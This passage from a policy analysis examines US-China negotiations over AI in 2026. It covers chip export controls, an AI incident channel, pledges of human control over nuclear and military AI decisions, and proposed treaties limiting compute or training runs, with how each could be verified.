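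Paul Triolo, also of the Asia Society, suggests in the same forum that Washington consider letting China share in defensive uses of such models. The Fudan University commentary is similarly hopeful about long-term cooperation, but it expects a shared understanding of minimum standards before any breakthrough. It interprets Bessent's phrase "two AI superpowers" as the first public American admission that China is a peer. In the same period, Bessent called the Chinese "substantially behind us".

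### Chips that China was slow to buy

The American accounts of the Beijing summit also conflicted over chips. Jamieson Greer, the US trade representative, said that chip controls were not a major topic. Trump said the next day that the subject had not come up, then said that it had and that "something could happen on that".

During the summit, Reuters reported that the Commerce Department had approved sales of Nvidia's H200 to about ten Chinese companies, up to 75,000 chips each. The total, about 750,000 chips, would have roughly 40% as much computing power as ChinaTalk estimates is already inside China, including smuggled chips. Nvidia had delivered none by 25 May.

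Under American rules from January 2026, the chips had to pass through the United States for testing, and the US government took a share of the revenue. Fudan University reports that these terms increased Chinese fears of tampering and hidden backdoors. Accepting the terms could also have looked like recognising Washington's authority over the supply chain. Lee describes a dispute inside China between AI companies that want the chips and security officials who want them used as a stopgap at most. AsiaOne reports that in November Bessent was still describing "a paucity of orders" for the H200.

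China therefore largely passed up a chance to narrow the gap, at least partly because the United States would control the supply. An American offer of chips in return for accepting a limit might be worth less to Beijing than the number of chips suggests, unless China could be sure that shipments would continue. China's complaints in Geneva are consistent with this reluctance if China wants dependable access, or the freedom to buy the tools to make its own chips.

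The two governments have also bargained over chip controls indirectly. Triolo recalls a pledge made in Busan, South Korea, in October 2025 that neither side would take steps the other considered a major escalation. For China this chiefly meant new American controls on semiconductors, and for the United States it meant Chinese controls on rare earths and other critical minerals. The pledge is the closest the two have come to trading compute for something else. It restrained new controls without limiting how much compute either side could hold, and it required no inspectors. Triolo sees no sign that the Beijing summit reaffirmed the pledge, and he warns that each new control invites retaliation.

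### The dialogue and the incident channel

American and Chinese officials discussed AI again during trade consultations in September, just before Xi's visit to Washington. Xinhua, China's state news agency, called the exchanges candid, in-depth and constructive (*Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues*, China Daily, 2026). The leaders then agreed to establish a regular dialogue and a channel for AI incidents.

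*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' texts, which are almost identical except for the name of the technology and the date of the next exchange. The Trump administration calls all AI "super intelligence." Stan (2026), in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, reports that both leaders had agreed to use the term, but the Chinese government's text still referred to AI. The White House did not define "incident." Before the summit, American negotiators had proposed alerts for incidents serious enough to threaten national security.

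In public, the two governments described the dialogue's purpose differently. Chinese officials called it an "important pathway" for advancing AI, according to The Express Tribune's *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI* (2026). Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, supported it but warned that it must not "drift toward global governance". According to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026), when Trump agreed to the alert system, he said he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership.

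The most detailed description of what China wanted from the November exchange comes from 玉渊谭天, in *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*. The author is a state-media account, known in English as Yuyuan Tantian, which cited people close to the Chinese negotiators. It listed three aims:

- a shared scale of AI risks, including what counts as a serious loss of control
- rules on which incidents each side must report, how quickly, what information it must share and what happens if it fails to report
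- a broader framework for AI governance, with full participation by China and a voice for more countries

None of these would limit compute or send inspectors to data centres. The second would still require some disclosure, which seems surprising for a country with so much to hide. One explanation is that incident reports would reveal little about how many chips a country has or where it got them. American companies also have more of the most capable models, so they might have to report a serious loss of control more often.

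Bessent described a more modest agenda in a speech on 10 November, covered in The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He expected the two sides to compare ways of testing advanced models before release and of keeping humans in charge. He also confirmed the plan for direct alerts about serious incidents. Neither his agenda nor China's addressed how much computing power each country should have.

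It is unclear whether the November exchange took place. On 8 October, a reporter asked when the dialogue would first meet and whether senior officials would attend. Chinese Foreign Ministry spokeswoman Mao Ning referred the question to the department responsible, according to Wallstreetcn's *中美人工智能对话机制首次会议将何时举行？*. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that the talks were due on 17 November and that neither government had explained who would staff the incident channel or what would follow an alert. A week later, Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) still described the exchange as planned for November.

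Neither government appears to have announced a separate session by 6 December. Officials may have met privately, or Washington may count the leaders' conversation in Shenzhen as the exchange it had promised "by November".

In the Caixin opinion piece, Gilad Abiri wants the two countries to discuss next what developers must do before they release a system. Requirements like these could apply equally to both countries' companies without changing how many chips either country has. Officials would still have to check that developers had complied, but they could do so without counting every chip in China.

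### Tighter chip rules days before Shenzhen

On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department restricted Chinese companies' ability to rent American chips in other countries. ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026) reports that overseas data centres serving companies in China and several other countries must now identify their end users. Exporters face additional licensing requirements for sales to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where American officials see a higher risk of diversion.

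Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, describes the measure as an interim final rule, which an agency can put into force before considering public comments. ABC News reported that the rule took effect immediately, but Inquisitr's *Commerce closes loophole letting Chinese firms rent US AI chips* (2026) reported a 90-day delay.

If the rule ended this access completely, the American lead would grow from about five to one to about eight to one, based on ChinaTalk's estimate of rented chips. The effect would be smaller if Chinese companies could keep renting chips already in place, or if data centres failed to identify their real customers. The reporting requirement could also give Washington information about Chinese computing power that China might refuse to disclose under a treaty.

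The timing makes the rule look like a message to Beijing, but American politics could also explain it. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had resigned the previous week after scrutiny of his ties to a former executive of Megaspeed, the Singaporean company that investigators suspect of diverting Nvidia chips to China. Bessent had publicly criticised the Commerce Department for acting too slowly against Megaspeed. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) reported that a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations suggested the department's export-control bureau had not written the new rule itself.

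Trump suggested that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick might have delayed the restrictions on Megaspeed to avoid a "blow up" in relations with China. If he was right, Washington was willing, at least for a while, to leave a gap in its chip controls to protect the relationship. Congress, however, has pressed for stricter controls. The House has passed a bill to extend them to remote access, and senators have proposed tracking AI chips and letting Congress review licences for sales to China. A treaty that capped American compute would need the support of two-thirds of the Senate.

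The leaders met despite the new restrictions. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) describes an hour of friendly talks. George Chen, a consultant quoted there, thought the two sides might start with farm trade because it was easier than AI or chip controls and could build trust. In the Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi warned Trump about Taiwan but did not mention chip controls. Beijing had suspended nuclear talks in 2024 over American arms sales to Taiwan, but it did not publicly threaten to end the AI dialogue over the chip rule.

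### How the record fits the two objections

American officials have repeatedly cited their country's lead as a reason to avoid restraint. Secretary of State Marco Rubio said it would be "dumb" to sell China cutting-edge technology that it could copy and use to overtake the United States. In November Bessent called the American lead the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. These statements fit the prediction that a leading state will resist parity, but the American objections are broader. Trump was wary of guardrails in general, even though some, such as testing requirements, would leave the ratio of chips unchanged. Kratsios objected to global governance, and would presumably still object if a treaty preserved the American lead.

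The administration wants the American lead in compute to grow, or at least wants American companies to remain free to build. These aims make a freeze at present levels harder to accept than it would probably be if parity were the only American concern. The November chip rule restricted Chinese access without limiting American construction, and the former White House official McGuire would widen the gap further before negotiating. For now, Washington can pursue a limit on China's compute without accepting one on its own.

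The evidence that China would object to an inspection is much weaker, because no American official appears to have asked for one during the AI talks. China is uneasy about American testing of H200s on their way to China because it fears that someone might tamper with them. That is a reason to distrust hardware from a rival, but it does not show that China would refuse to let inspectors count chips in its data centres.

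American supporters of the talks have given China some reason to be careful. In July, former US officials argued that an AI safety dialogue would give Washington valuable insight into China's advances and vulnerabilities, according to *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow 2026). They were addressing an American audience, but a Chinese official could cite the same argument against admitting inspectors. The incident rules that China reportedly wants suggest that it will discuss some disclosure if the requirement is mutual and does not expose its chips.

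### What the two governments may have kept private

The official accounts differ in what they include, so a topic's absence from them is not reliable evidence that it was not discussed. The White House left AI out of its fact sheet in May, but the Chinese government later announced an agreement to discuss it. In November Bessent described an understanding about military decisions that Xinhua's account did not mention. The leaders or their negotiators could likewise have discussed a compute cap without either government reporting it.

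Governments also have reasons to keep secret which concessions they would make. If a US negotiator publicly named the lowest ratio of compute the United States would accept, China would probably start bargaining from there. In 1921, Japan's public position on the naval ratio likewise hid how far Admiral Kato was privately willing to compromise.

Actions that hurt a government's own companies are somewhat better evidence than speeches. Restrictions on rented chips reduce American companies' business, and the slow purchases of H200s leave Chinese developers with less computing power. These choices show that both governments will tolerate some losses to control the supply of compute. They do not show what either would accept in an agreement, because a government may impose a restriction now to trade it away later.

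A specific offer, such as a proposed ratio or a request to count the chips at one data centre on each side, would be more informative. The two presidents expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December, and their trade truce runs until 10 January 2027. The announced agenda for their meeting covers tariffs and the truce, and there is no public sign of a proposal to limit compute.

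## Restrictions on weapon uses compared with limits on compute

Neither government has publicly proposed a limit on computing power, but American and Chinese leaders have discussed what AI may decide in war. In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Two years later, by the American account, Donald Trump and Xi agreed that humans should take part in major military decisions. Such rules are easier to agree on than limits on chips, but they may not burden both sides evenly, because each president may have given up only things that his armed forces did not want to do.

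### The nuclear pledge of November 2024

Biden and Xi met in Lima on 16 November 2024, during a summit of Pacific economies. Both governments' summaries of the meeting included a one-sentence pledge to keep nuclear weapons under human control, with no definitions, inspections or penalties. Both governments also called for care in developing military AI but did not say what that meant.

The pledge on human control of nuclear weapons required almost no change in American policy, because the country's 2022 nuclear policy review had already promised to keep a human involved in every action critical to a president's decision to use them. China's leaders had little reason to object either. They keep close political control of their nuclear forces, and a leader who let software order a launch would be giving up the most important decision he could make. McGuire, who is sceptical of most agreements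 with Beijing, calls the pledge "sensible and important".

The Lima pledge does not cover software that informs the person making the decision. Suppose an early-warning system wrongly reports incoming missiles and a leader has ten minutes to respond. A human would still make the decision, as the pledge requires, but it would be based on the false report. The American review went further because it also covered the actions that inform the decision.

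### Different accounts of Shenzhen

The evidence for the 2026 understanding comes mainly from Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who described it on television the day after the leaders met in Shenzhen. AsiaOne reports that he worded the rule in several ways, saying that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, that AI should not be autonomous "for major military actions", and that no major operation should be "launched without a human being involved".

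These are very different rules. The first would cover a ship's gun that shoots down incoming missiles by itself. The last would apply only to the start of an operation, so a general could order an attack and then let drones choose their own targets for days.

China's account does not confirm any of them. Xinhua reported that Xi said the two countries should work together to ensure that AI always remains under human control. This was a recommendation rather than a report of an agreement, and it did not mention the armed forces. The same report records one agreement, to draw up an action plan for the relationship as a whole, so Chinese officials were willing to announce agreements from the meeting but did not announce this one.

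Xi had been saying much the same for months. Moneycontrol Hindi's *‘AI इंसानों के कंट्रोल में रहे’* (2026) reports that he told Trump at the White House in September that the two leading AI powers had a responsibility to keep the technology under human control. Foreign Minister Wang Yi, summarizing that visit in Guangming Online's *Xi's state visit leads to new progress in constructive China-U.S. relationship* (2026), mentioned an agreement to prevent the misuse and abuse of AI. China evidently supports human control as a general principle, but that principle could still allow a great deal of autonomy in weapons.

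No text of the understanding appears to have been published by 6 December. Trump and Xi did issue a written declaration with Vladimir Putin in Shenzhen. Croucher (2026), in *Trump, Xi, and Putin's warless peace declaration*, summarises its contents as reform of the United Nations, fuel supplies, officials' immunity from international courts and the dangers of nuclear war, with no mention of AI. On 28 November Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, noted that neither side had explained how the understanding would work.

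Trump described the result more loosely than Bessent did. He said that he and Xi had agreed it was good to have guardrails for AI, according to Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). Their meeting lasted about an hour, and Ng reports that Trump's opening remarks dealt with trade, farm exports and Iran. Trump and Xi may well have agreed on a principle in that time, but they probably did not work out which military decisions it covers.

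### A principle accepted and numbers refused

The declaration with Putin is a useful comparison because it concerned nuclear weapons, where China is also behind. The three leaders repeated that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought", and promised a dialogue on nuclear risks without setting a date. They announced no talks on reducing their arsenals. Reuters notes that China has consistently rejected such talks.

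On the same day, China accepted a statement about the use of nuclear weapons and avoided any commitment about how many each country may have. This is consistent with the idea that a lagging state finds rules about use easier to accept. But the statement also required very little of China. Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev had agreed on the same words in 1985, and Putin told reporters that nobody would be forced to comply with the declaration. Daryl Kimball, who directs the Arms Control Association in Washington, welcomed the reaffirmation but said that much more than rhetoric was needed.

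### Why such rules need no count of chips

A rule about who decides to use a weapon applies to a chain of command, without limiting how many chips a country has. The United States could keep building data centres, and China could keep its chip holdings secret. Counting chips would reveal little about compliance, since the software that guides a drone can run on a small processor inside the drone.

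Bessent made a similar point when he said the understanding had "nothing to do with competition". As he described it, the rule would not reduce the American lead, so he could support it in the same week Washington tightened its chip controls.

A stricter rule could still reduce the military value of having more compute, even if it applied equally to both states. In a hypothetical example, better AI lets the leading state find a target and plan an attack in 10 seconds, while the lagging state needs 40, so the leading state is four times as fast. If both must then wait 60 seconds for a person to approve the attack, the totals are 70 and 100 seconds, and the leading state is only about 1.4 times as fast.

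A leader that expects to win through faster AI would therefore object to a strict approval rule for much the same reason it objects to parity. It would not have that objection to a rule that only requires a human to start an operation, because a minute's delay makes no difference to a plan that takes days to prepare.

### What each government means by an autonomous weapon

China has told the United Nations that it would support banning some autonomous weapons, but it defines them very narrowly. In a working paper from 2022, it called a weapon unacceptable if it had all of these features:

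- It is lethal.
- It acts without any human intervention throughout its task.
- Nobody can stop it once it has started.
- It kills indiscriminately.
- It can learn from its surroundings and extend its own abilities beyond what people expect.

A drone that finds and attacks targets by itself would be acceptable under this definition if its operator could call it back. Few armed forces would want a weapon they could not stop, and the laws of war already forbid indiscriminate attacks. China could therefore sign a ban on such weapons without giving up anything it is likely to want. In 2018 its delegates also said they supported a ban on using fully autonomous weapons but not on developing them. Under such a ban, a state could build the weapons in peacetime and decide during a war whether to comply.

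The Pentagon's definition is much broader. Its directive, revised in 2023, covers any weapon that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further action by an operator. The directive permits these weapons but requires designs that allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and senior officials must review some weapons before development and again before use. The appropriate level varies with the weapon and the situation.

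China's proposed ban is strict but covers almost no weapons, and the American directive forbids few of the many weapons it covers. Both allow a commander to launch a swarm of drones that choose their own targets if he has judged the attack lawful beforehand, though China's ban also requires that he be able to stop it. If the Shenzhen understanding requires no more than this, both governments can comply without changing their plans.

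### The UN talks and the military AI summits

Most international discussion of autonomous weapons takes place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts arms such as blinding lasers. Its members have discussed the subject since 2014 and gave a group of experts until 2026 to draft elements of a possible agreement. The group works by consensus, so either the United States or China can block a result. American delegates have generally argued that the existing laws of war are sufficient and have preferred voluntary principles to a new treaty. China has been more open in principle to a binding agreement, but under its narrow definition of autonomous weapons.

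Governments have also held three summits on the responsible use of military AI, known as REAIM, which ended with voluntary statements.

| Occasion | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| REAIM summit in The Hague, February 2023: call for responsible use | Endorsed | Endorsed |
| American declaration on military AI, 2023 | Wrote it | Did not endorse |
| UN General Assembly resolution on autonomous weapons, December 2023 | In favour | Abstained |
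| REAIM summit in Seoul, September 2024: blueprint for action | Endorsed | Did not endorse |
| UN committee vote on autonomous weapons, November 2025 | Against | Abstained |
| REAIM summit in A Coruña, Spain, February 2026: list of principles | Did not endorse | Did not endorse |

This record suggests that use restrictions are not easy to accept even though they leave chips alone. None of these documents would have limited either country's compute or admitted an inspector, yet China declined most of them and the United States began to refuse them after Trump returned to office. The vote of November 2025 was 156 to 5, with the United States and Russia among the five opposed. In A Coruña, 35 of the 85 countries present signed.

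In Shenzhen in November, the United States accepted a spoken understanding that sounds much like the written principles it had declined in Spain in February. One explanation is that the Trump administration prefers direct deals with Beijing to documents written by many countries. Another is that a spoken understanding commits it to less than a written list of principles. China may also find it easier to support human control in general terms than to endorse a text largely written by the United States and its allies. None of these explanations involves the compute gap.

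### Autonomy in a war over Taiwan

Autonomy helps armed forces most when they cannot stay in contact with their weapons. A remotely piloted drone is useless if the enemy jams its radio link, but a drone that can choose its own target may still be able to attack. In a war over Taiwan, both sides would jam each other heavily, so a rule requiring a person to approve every strike could leave them unable to use many of their drones.

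American planners have publicly linked autonomous weapons to a possible war over Taiwan. In 2023 the Pentagon announced the Replicator programme, which aimed to field thousands of cheap autonomous systems within two years to offset China's larger numbers of ships, missiles and troops. Admiral Samuel Paparo, the US commander in the Pacific, said in 2024 that he wanted to turn the Taiwan Strait into an "unmanned hellscape" and delay an invasion for a month. China's armed forces have their own plans for what they call intelligentised warfare, and can draw on the world's largest drone industry. They would also fight close to home, where communications are easier to maintain and repair.

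Suppose, again with invented figures, that each side has 1,000 drones. Because of jamming, American operators can communicate with 30% of theirs and Chinese operators with 70%. If a human only has to order the operation, each side can use all 1,000. If a human must approve each target, the United States can use 300 and China can use 700, even though the rule is the same for both countries.

A strict rule on weapon autonomy might hurt China more than the United States if American satellite links proved harder to jam than expected, or if China came to depend more on autonomy than the United States does. Neither government publishes how much of its war plan relies on weapons acting alone. Outsiders can estimate how many chips each country has, but they have little basis for judging which country would lose more from such a rule. The two governments may not know either, because each would need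 to understand the other's secret plans as well as its own.

### Promises that nobody can check

A government would find it very hard to tell whether its rival was keeping a promise to restrict AI in weapons, because a permitted weapon may differ from a forbidden one only in its software. For nuclear weapons, an inspector would have to examine the command system itself, which is among the last things either country would show a rival. Even then, the inspector could confirm only that a person had to approve a launch, not whether that person would think carefully or simply accept whatever the computer recommended.

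The physicists Mark Gubrud and Jürgen Altmann proposed a partial remedy in 2013. Each state would keep sealed records showing that a human had authorised each attack, and would publish only a hash of each record, as in Cankaya's proposal for training records. If a strike later caused a dispute, investigators could ask for the record and check it against the hash. The system would expose very little in peacetime. It would be less useful in a war, when a state is unlikely to hand over its records. A record of an approval also doesn't show how well the person understood what they were approving.

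In Coe and Vaynman's model, states can rely on a promise without inspection only when breaking it would bring little benefit. In the invented example used earlier, successful cheating doubled a state's share of the stakes from 40% to 80%. If the other side could not catch any attempts, the state would be deterred only if cheating raised its share to no more than about 56%.

The nuclear pledge probably meets this condition. A leader has little to gain from letting software launch nuclear weapons, except perhaps a guarantee of retaliation if an enemy killed him first. The Soviet Union built a partly automatic system called Perimeter for that purpose in the 1980s, but by most accounts it still left the final step to officers in a bunker. A promise to keep humans in control of every drone over the Taiwan Strait is much less likely to meet the condition, because a losing side could gain a lot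 by breaking the promise.

### Whether nuclear launch is a class of one

Before the Beijing summit in May 2026, McGuire argued that nuclear launch was "likely a class of one", the only military activity in which the United States and China would willingly give up the advantages of AI. He also warned that the 2024 pledge was not a template for agreements constraining China's development of AI.

Bessent's description of Shenzhen seems to contradict this, since it extends human control to conventional operations. If the leaders agreed that humans must be involved in any military decision AI makes, and their armed forces comply, then McGuire was wrong. But if they agreed only that a human must launch a major operation, AI could still choose the time and place of an attack, assign the weapons and guide them to their targets. Like the nuclear pledge, this version would require neither country to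 give up much, since no government is known to want software that starts wars without orders. Beijing has not confirmed either version, but the weaker one fits its public statements better.

A published text in both languages would be stronger evidence against him, especially if it named something both armed forces now want to automate, such as attacks on crewed ships or on early-warning satellites.

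McGuire also says that an AI safety agreement would be impossible to verify and that China would probably not comply with it. But he approves of the 2024 pledge, which is at least as hard to verify. He therefore seems to support only rules that forbid nothing either side wants to do. Most useful restrictions on military AI would fail that test, whichever country had more chips.

His account of Chinese thinking gives some reason to expect Beijing to treat limits on weapon uses differently from limits on compute. He reports that leading Chinese military strategists describe arms control as a "struggle" in which great powers protect their advantages, and that they blame Soviet concessions for weakening the Soviet Union. A freeze on compute would fit this description because it would preserve the American lead, while a rule on nuclear launch would preserve no advantage for either side.

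He attributes part of China's distrust to its never having gone through anything like the Cuban Missile Crisis. Nine months after that crisis, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to set up a hotline and to ban most kinds of nuclear tests. Neither agreement limited the size of their arsenals. The first limits on missile numbers came nine years later, when the Soviet Union had more missiles than the United States. If AI agreements followed the same path, rules on use would come well before limits on compute, which might not be possible until China had caught up in some important respect.

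### Who loses what, and which dangers remain

The table compares limits on compute with restrictions on use. It separates lenient from strict use restrictions because their effects differ so much.

| Rule | What the United States loses | What China loses | What inspectors must see | Danger it reduces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capacity cap | Some of its lead, or the freedom to extend it | The chance to catch up, under a freeze; much less under a high common ceiling | The number and location of all chips | Most dangers from advanced AI, by slowing it generally |
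| Training threshold | The ability to turn more chips into larger models | The same if the limit is low; nothing yet if the limit is beyond its reach | Where the chips are and what they have run | Dangerous abilities that come with larger models |
| Use restriction: a human decides on nuclear launch | Almost nothing | Almost nothing | Nothing, as agreed in 2024 | A nuclear launch ordered by software |
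| Use restriction: a human starts each major operation | Almost nothing | Almost nothing | Nothing, as far as is known | A war begun by software |
| Use restriction: a human approves each attack | Speed, and any drone out of contact | The same, but perhaps in a different amount | Weapon software and records of command | Mistaken attacks and rapid escalation |

Lenient restrictions burden both sides about equally because they impose almost no burden on either. Strict restrictions would change how both countries fight, and they would raise the two problems that make limits on compute difficult. One side would probably lose more than the other, and each would want to see the other's military secrets before trusting it to comply. China would not have to reveal how few chips it has, as it would under a compute cap, but both countries would have to reveal how their weapons work, so the exposure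 would no longer fall mainly on China.

Restrictions on weapon uses also don't address many of the dangers of AI. They don't cover a criminal group that uses a model to attack a hospital or design a pathogen, or a company that loses control of a system it is training, because neither is making a military decision. The two governments could keep every promise about human control of weapons while their companies built more and more powerful models, which is partly why they find these promises acceptable.

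Compute limits are also harder to abandon quickly than restrictions on weapon uses. A state that has promised human approval for every attack can change its software on the first day of a war, when it has most reason to do so. If it has kept to a cap on compute, however, it would need months or years to make the missing chips and build data centres for them. The difference is smaller for a training threshold, because a state may already own enough chips for a forbidden run, which would take only weeks or months.

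## Proposed bargains and whether they meet both objections

Rules about weapons leave out many of the dangers that worry supporters of an agreement, so several researchers have proposed bargains that would cover computing power or the training of models. A successful bargain must either leave the United States enough of its lead or compensate it for what it gives up, and must also let China prove compliance without exposing too much. Before the Washington summit, Campbell (2026), in *The Narrow Path to a Trump-Xi AI Deal*, judged a sweeping agreement to slow AI unlikely but saw a possible opening for cooperation on the most dangerous risks. Some proposals would change the rule to reduce the burden on each side, while others would use rewards or threats to persuade whichever side is reluctant.

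### One threshold for both countries

The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American group that wants to prevent superintelligence until developers know how to control it. The agreement would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, so the United States could not use its extra chips to train larger models. China would accept the same limit and have to keep any group of more than 16 H100-equivalents in a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule could apply to well-equipped university laboratories as well as large companies.

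The United States would keep its chips, which would give it some protection if the agreement collapsed. The five big American companies could restart with about 14 million H100-equivalents, against about 1.8 million inside China, and that advantage is a danger to China. Scher and colleagues recognise that leaving chips in place could make a breakout too quick to stop. If governments dismantled the chips and the industry that makes them, a violator might need a decade or more to rebuild, but everyone would lose the use of today's AI.

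A fixed threshold also becomes less restrictive each year as developers find better methods. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three annually. At that rate, in a little over four years a run of 10²² FLOP would produce a model as capable as a run of 10²⁴ FLOP does now. The draft therefore restricts research on better methods too, and governments would check compliance by interviewing researchers and encouraging whistleblowers. American companies would probably lose more from this restriction, since they have more chips for experiments. China would have to allow interviews with its researchers as well as inspections of its data centres.

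The draft gives the two countries equal standing in one respect, as the first members of the council that governs the agreement and can change its thresholds. An American president who accepted equal votes alongside unequal computing power would need China's consent to resume development, and opponents could say that this amounts to parity.

Scher and colleagues would introduce the agreement in stages, beginning with confidence-building and transparency. Many arms agreements developed this way, but China would have to make its largest concession, revealing information, before the United States had given up anything. A first stage that covered only new chips, or a few sites in each country, would be easier for Beijing to accept.

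Supporters can answer the American objection by arguing that a lead is worth little if the race ends in disaster. Scher and colleagues consider even a 10% chance of human extinction unacceptable. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) concludes that both countries have a vital interest in avoiding a race, and expresses doubt that China is clearly trying to beat the United States to superintelligence. This argument persuades only a government that already takes the risk seriously, and Scher and colleagues concede that neither government did in 2025.

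China may also suspect the motive behind American restraint. In September 2026 the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI called for slower development. Chinese experts quoted in *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026), an article in the state newspaper Global Times, saw the calls as another way to contain China. A threshold set just above what Chinese companies can reach would ease that suspicion more than one at 10²⁴ FLOP, but only the United States would then give anything up.

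### Inspecting mostly the leader

Inspectors could instead spend most of their time in American data centres. A rule that lets each side leave the same number of chips unexplained would produce this result without naming either country. If the allowance were 50,000 H100-equivalents, the American companies would have to account for about 99.6% of their chips and China for about 97% of those inside its borders.

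The rule would address China's complaint that equal percentages let the United States hide more. It would do less to address exposure, because China would still have to account for nearly everything. Washington could accept much looser checks in China only if a small hidden share could do little harm. One-twentieth of the chips in China, running at half their peak speed, could pass 10²⁷ FLOP in about four months and 10²⁴ FLOP in about three hours. Light inspection of China therefore makes sense only with a high threshold and visits at least every few months.

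American companies would show a rival how they work and learn little about the rival's work in return. The United States might still agree if it wanted to reassure China and was confident of its lead. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) examines how the United States could show restraint and discusses the objection that doing so would concede too much. Showing restraint could make China less likely to rush, even without a treaty.

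If its lead is very secure, though, the United States may not need China's cooperation. Scher and Thiergart point out that strong export controls and very strong protection of model weights might together let the United States control the most advanced AI development through its own laws, at least for a while. China would then be the country asking for inspections, and it would have to offer something in return.

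### Warning without a cap

Under Daley's proposal, each country would declare its large training runs in advance but would not have to limit them. A secretariat run by both countries would receive records that the operators could not secretly alter, compare them with chip inventories, and ask for access if the two did not match.

A deal to declare large training runs in advance would answer the United States' objection to a cap, because it could keep building data centres and training larger models. But it would be telling China when to expect the next American advance and getting few warnings in return. By Epoch AI's rough estimates, a requirement to declare runs above 10²⁵ FLOP would have covered Grok 4 and GPT-5 but not China's Kimi K2 Thinking.

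Daley thinks the deal is plausible if both governments expect development to continue, neither expects a small lead to become a lasting monopoly, and the harm from an emergency effort to catch up would outweigh the benefit of secrecy. The leading country would refuse if it expected its next model to give it a decisive advantage, because a warning would give its rival time to respond. The deal is therefore most acceptable when a decisive advantage seems least likely, which is also when a warning matters least.

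The follower's problem also remains in part. To show that it has no undeclared runs, China would have to give the secretariat an inventory of its chips. The secretariat could use one of the privacy methods now in development to withhold the total from Washington, but Chinese officials would have to trust it to do so.

Daley also warns that a system that finds a forbidden run only after the developer has finished and copied the model provides information too late to serve as a warning. He wants monitoring during training, a quick procedure for challenges, and penalties agreed in advance, such as closer inspection or a loss of market access. The incident channel that Stan reported in September falls well short of this, since neither government has promised to announce a training run.

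### Plan A and matched safety research

The most detailed proposal is Plan A, which the AI Futures Project, an American research group, published in July 2026. The group's *AI 2040* presents it as a scenario that recommends a policy, without predicting that governments will adopt it. In the scenario, the United States and China agree in 2029 to avoid a race. As Gan summarises the rest, they pause in 2035, when AI has reached the level of top human experts, and restart in 2040. Inspectors count chips and audit data centres, and companies may train models only in audited clusters. Thomas Larsen, who co-wrote the plan, told Axios (*First look*, 2026) that development should take "maybe a decade or so, as opposed to just a single year".

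Plan A would deliberately erase much of the leader's advantage. It would make all AI research public, and dozens of companies around the world would catch up with the best. The AI Futures Project replies that the American lead is worth less than it seems. It expects whoever wins a race to be only slightly ahead and unwilling to slow down alone for safety.

China would have to disclose all its chips, which is the disclosure it has most reason to resist. In return it would get American research methods, which are valuable to a country that may owe much of its progress to copying. But sharing those methods would also give the leader less time to respond to a breakout. In the simplest version of Gan's formula, a rival six months behind needs 12 months to catch a leader that stops. If open research doubled the speed of copying, the rival would need only about eight.

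Supporters rely heavily on chip tracking. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* describes the resulting deal as "trustless", because neither country could cheat even if it wanted to. Present methods do not justify that description. A state trying hard to conceal a site might be able to hide tens of thousands of chips, and the more ambitious hardware safeguards exist only as designs.

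*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* argues that Plan A is only half of an agreement because it explains at length how governments would make compute visible but gives them no procedure for deciding how fast models may improve or when the pause should end. If the United States and China had equal votes, the lagging state would gain parity in the decisions that matter most. If votes depended on compute, China would be putting its chips under a body that Washington controlled.

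Gan's results raise doubts about the length of Plan A's pause. It would last 60 months, but in Gan's main example support for a pause ends after 18.9 months. A limit on new chips could extend the pause, but would bring back the dispute over how many chips each country may have.

Gan also examines an agreement that commits the lagging state to as much safety research as the leader does. The main example assumes that the lagging state learns about safety at half the leader's rate, which makes it a danger to both countries. If both race, Gan's simulation gives an 80% chance of catastrophe. A joint pause of 24 months lowers the chance to 7% if the first country to finish can make the other's programme safe, but only to 79% if the second country carries on with its own programme.

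Matched safety research therefore gives the United States something it should want from a weaker rival, without requiring equal numbers of chips. China would gain safety knowledge if the United States shared its methods, but it would have to show that it was doing the promised research. The commitment makes cooperation more valuable and a breakout less tempting, which extends support for the pause to 25.5 months. This is useful, but it covers less than half of Plan A's pause.

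### Payment in chips, access or money

Washington could offer Beijing something in return for admitting inspectors. Chips are the most obvious offer, since China complained about export controls when the two governments first discussed AI. But every chip delivered would narrow the American lead. AI Frontiers reports Chinese orders for more than two million H200s, and filling them would cut that lead from about eight to one to less than four to one if American stocks stayed the same.

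To limit this loss, AI Frontiers suggests that the United States sell China chips equal in quality to the best China can make, and aim to keep its overall advantage in computing power at a fixed ratio. If the American stock of chips doubled, China's could double as well, partly with American chips. Washington would not need an exact count of China's chips, because it could sell fewer the next year if it found that China had more than expected. This would resemble an informal cap enforced by the seller, with China's stock able to grow but not to catch up.

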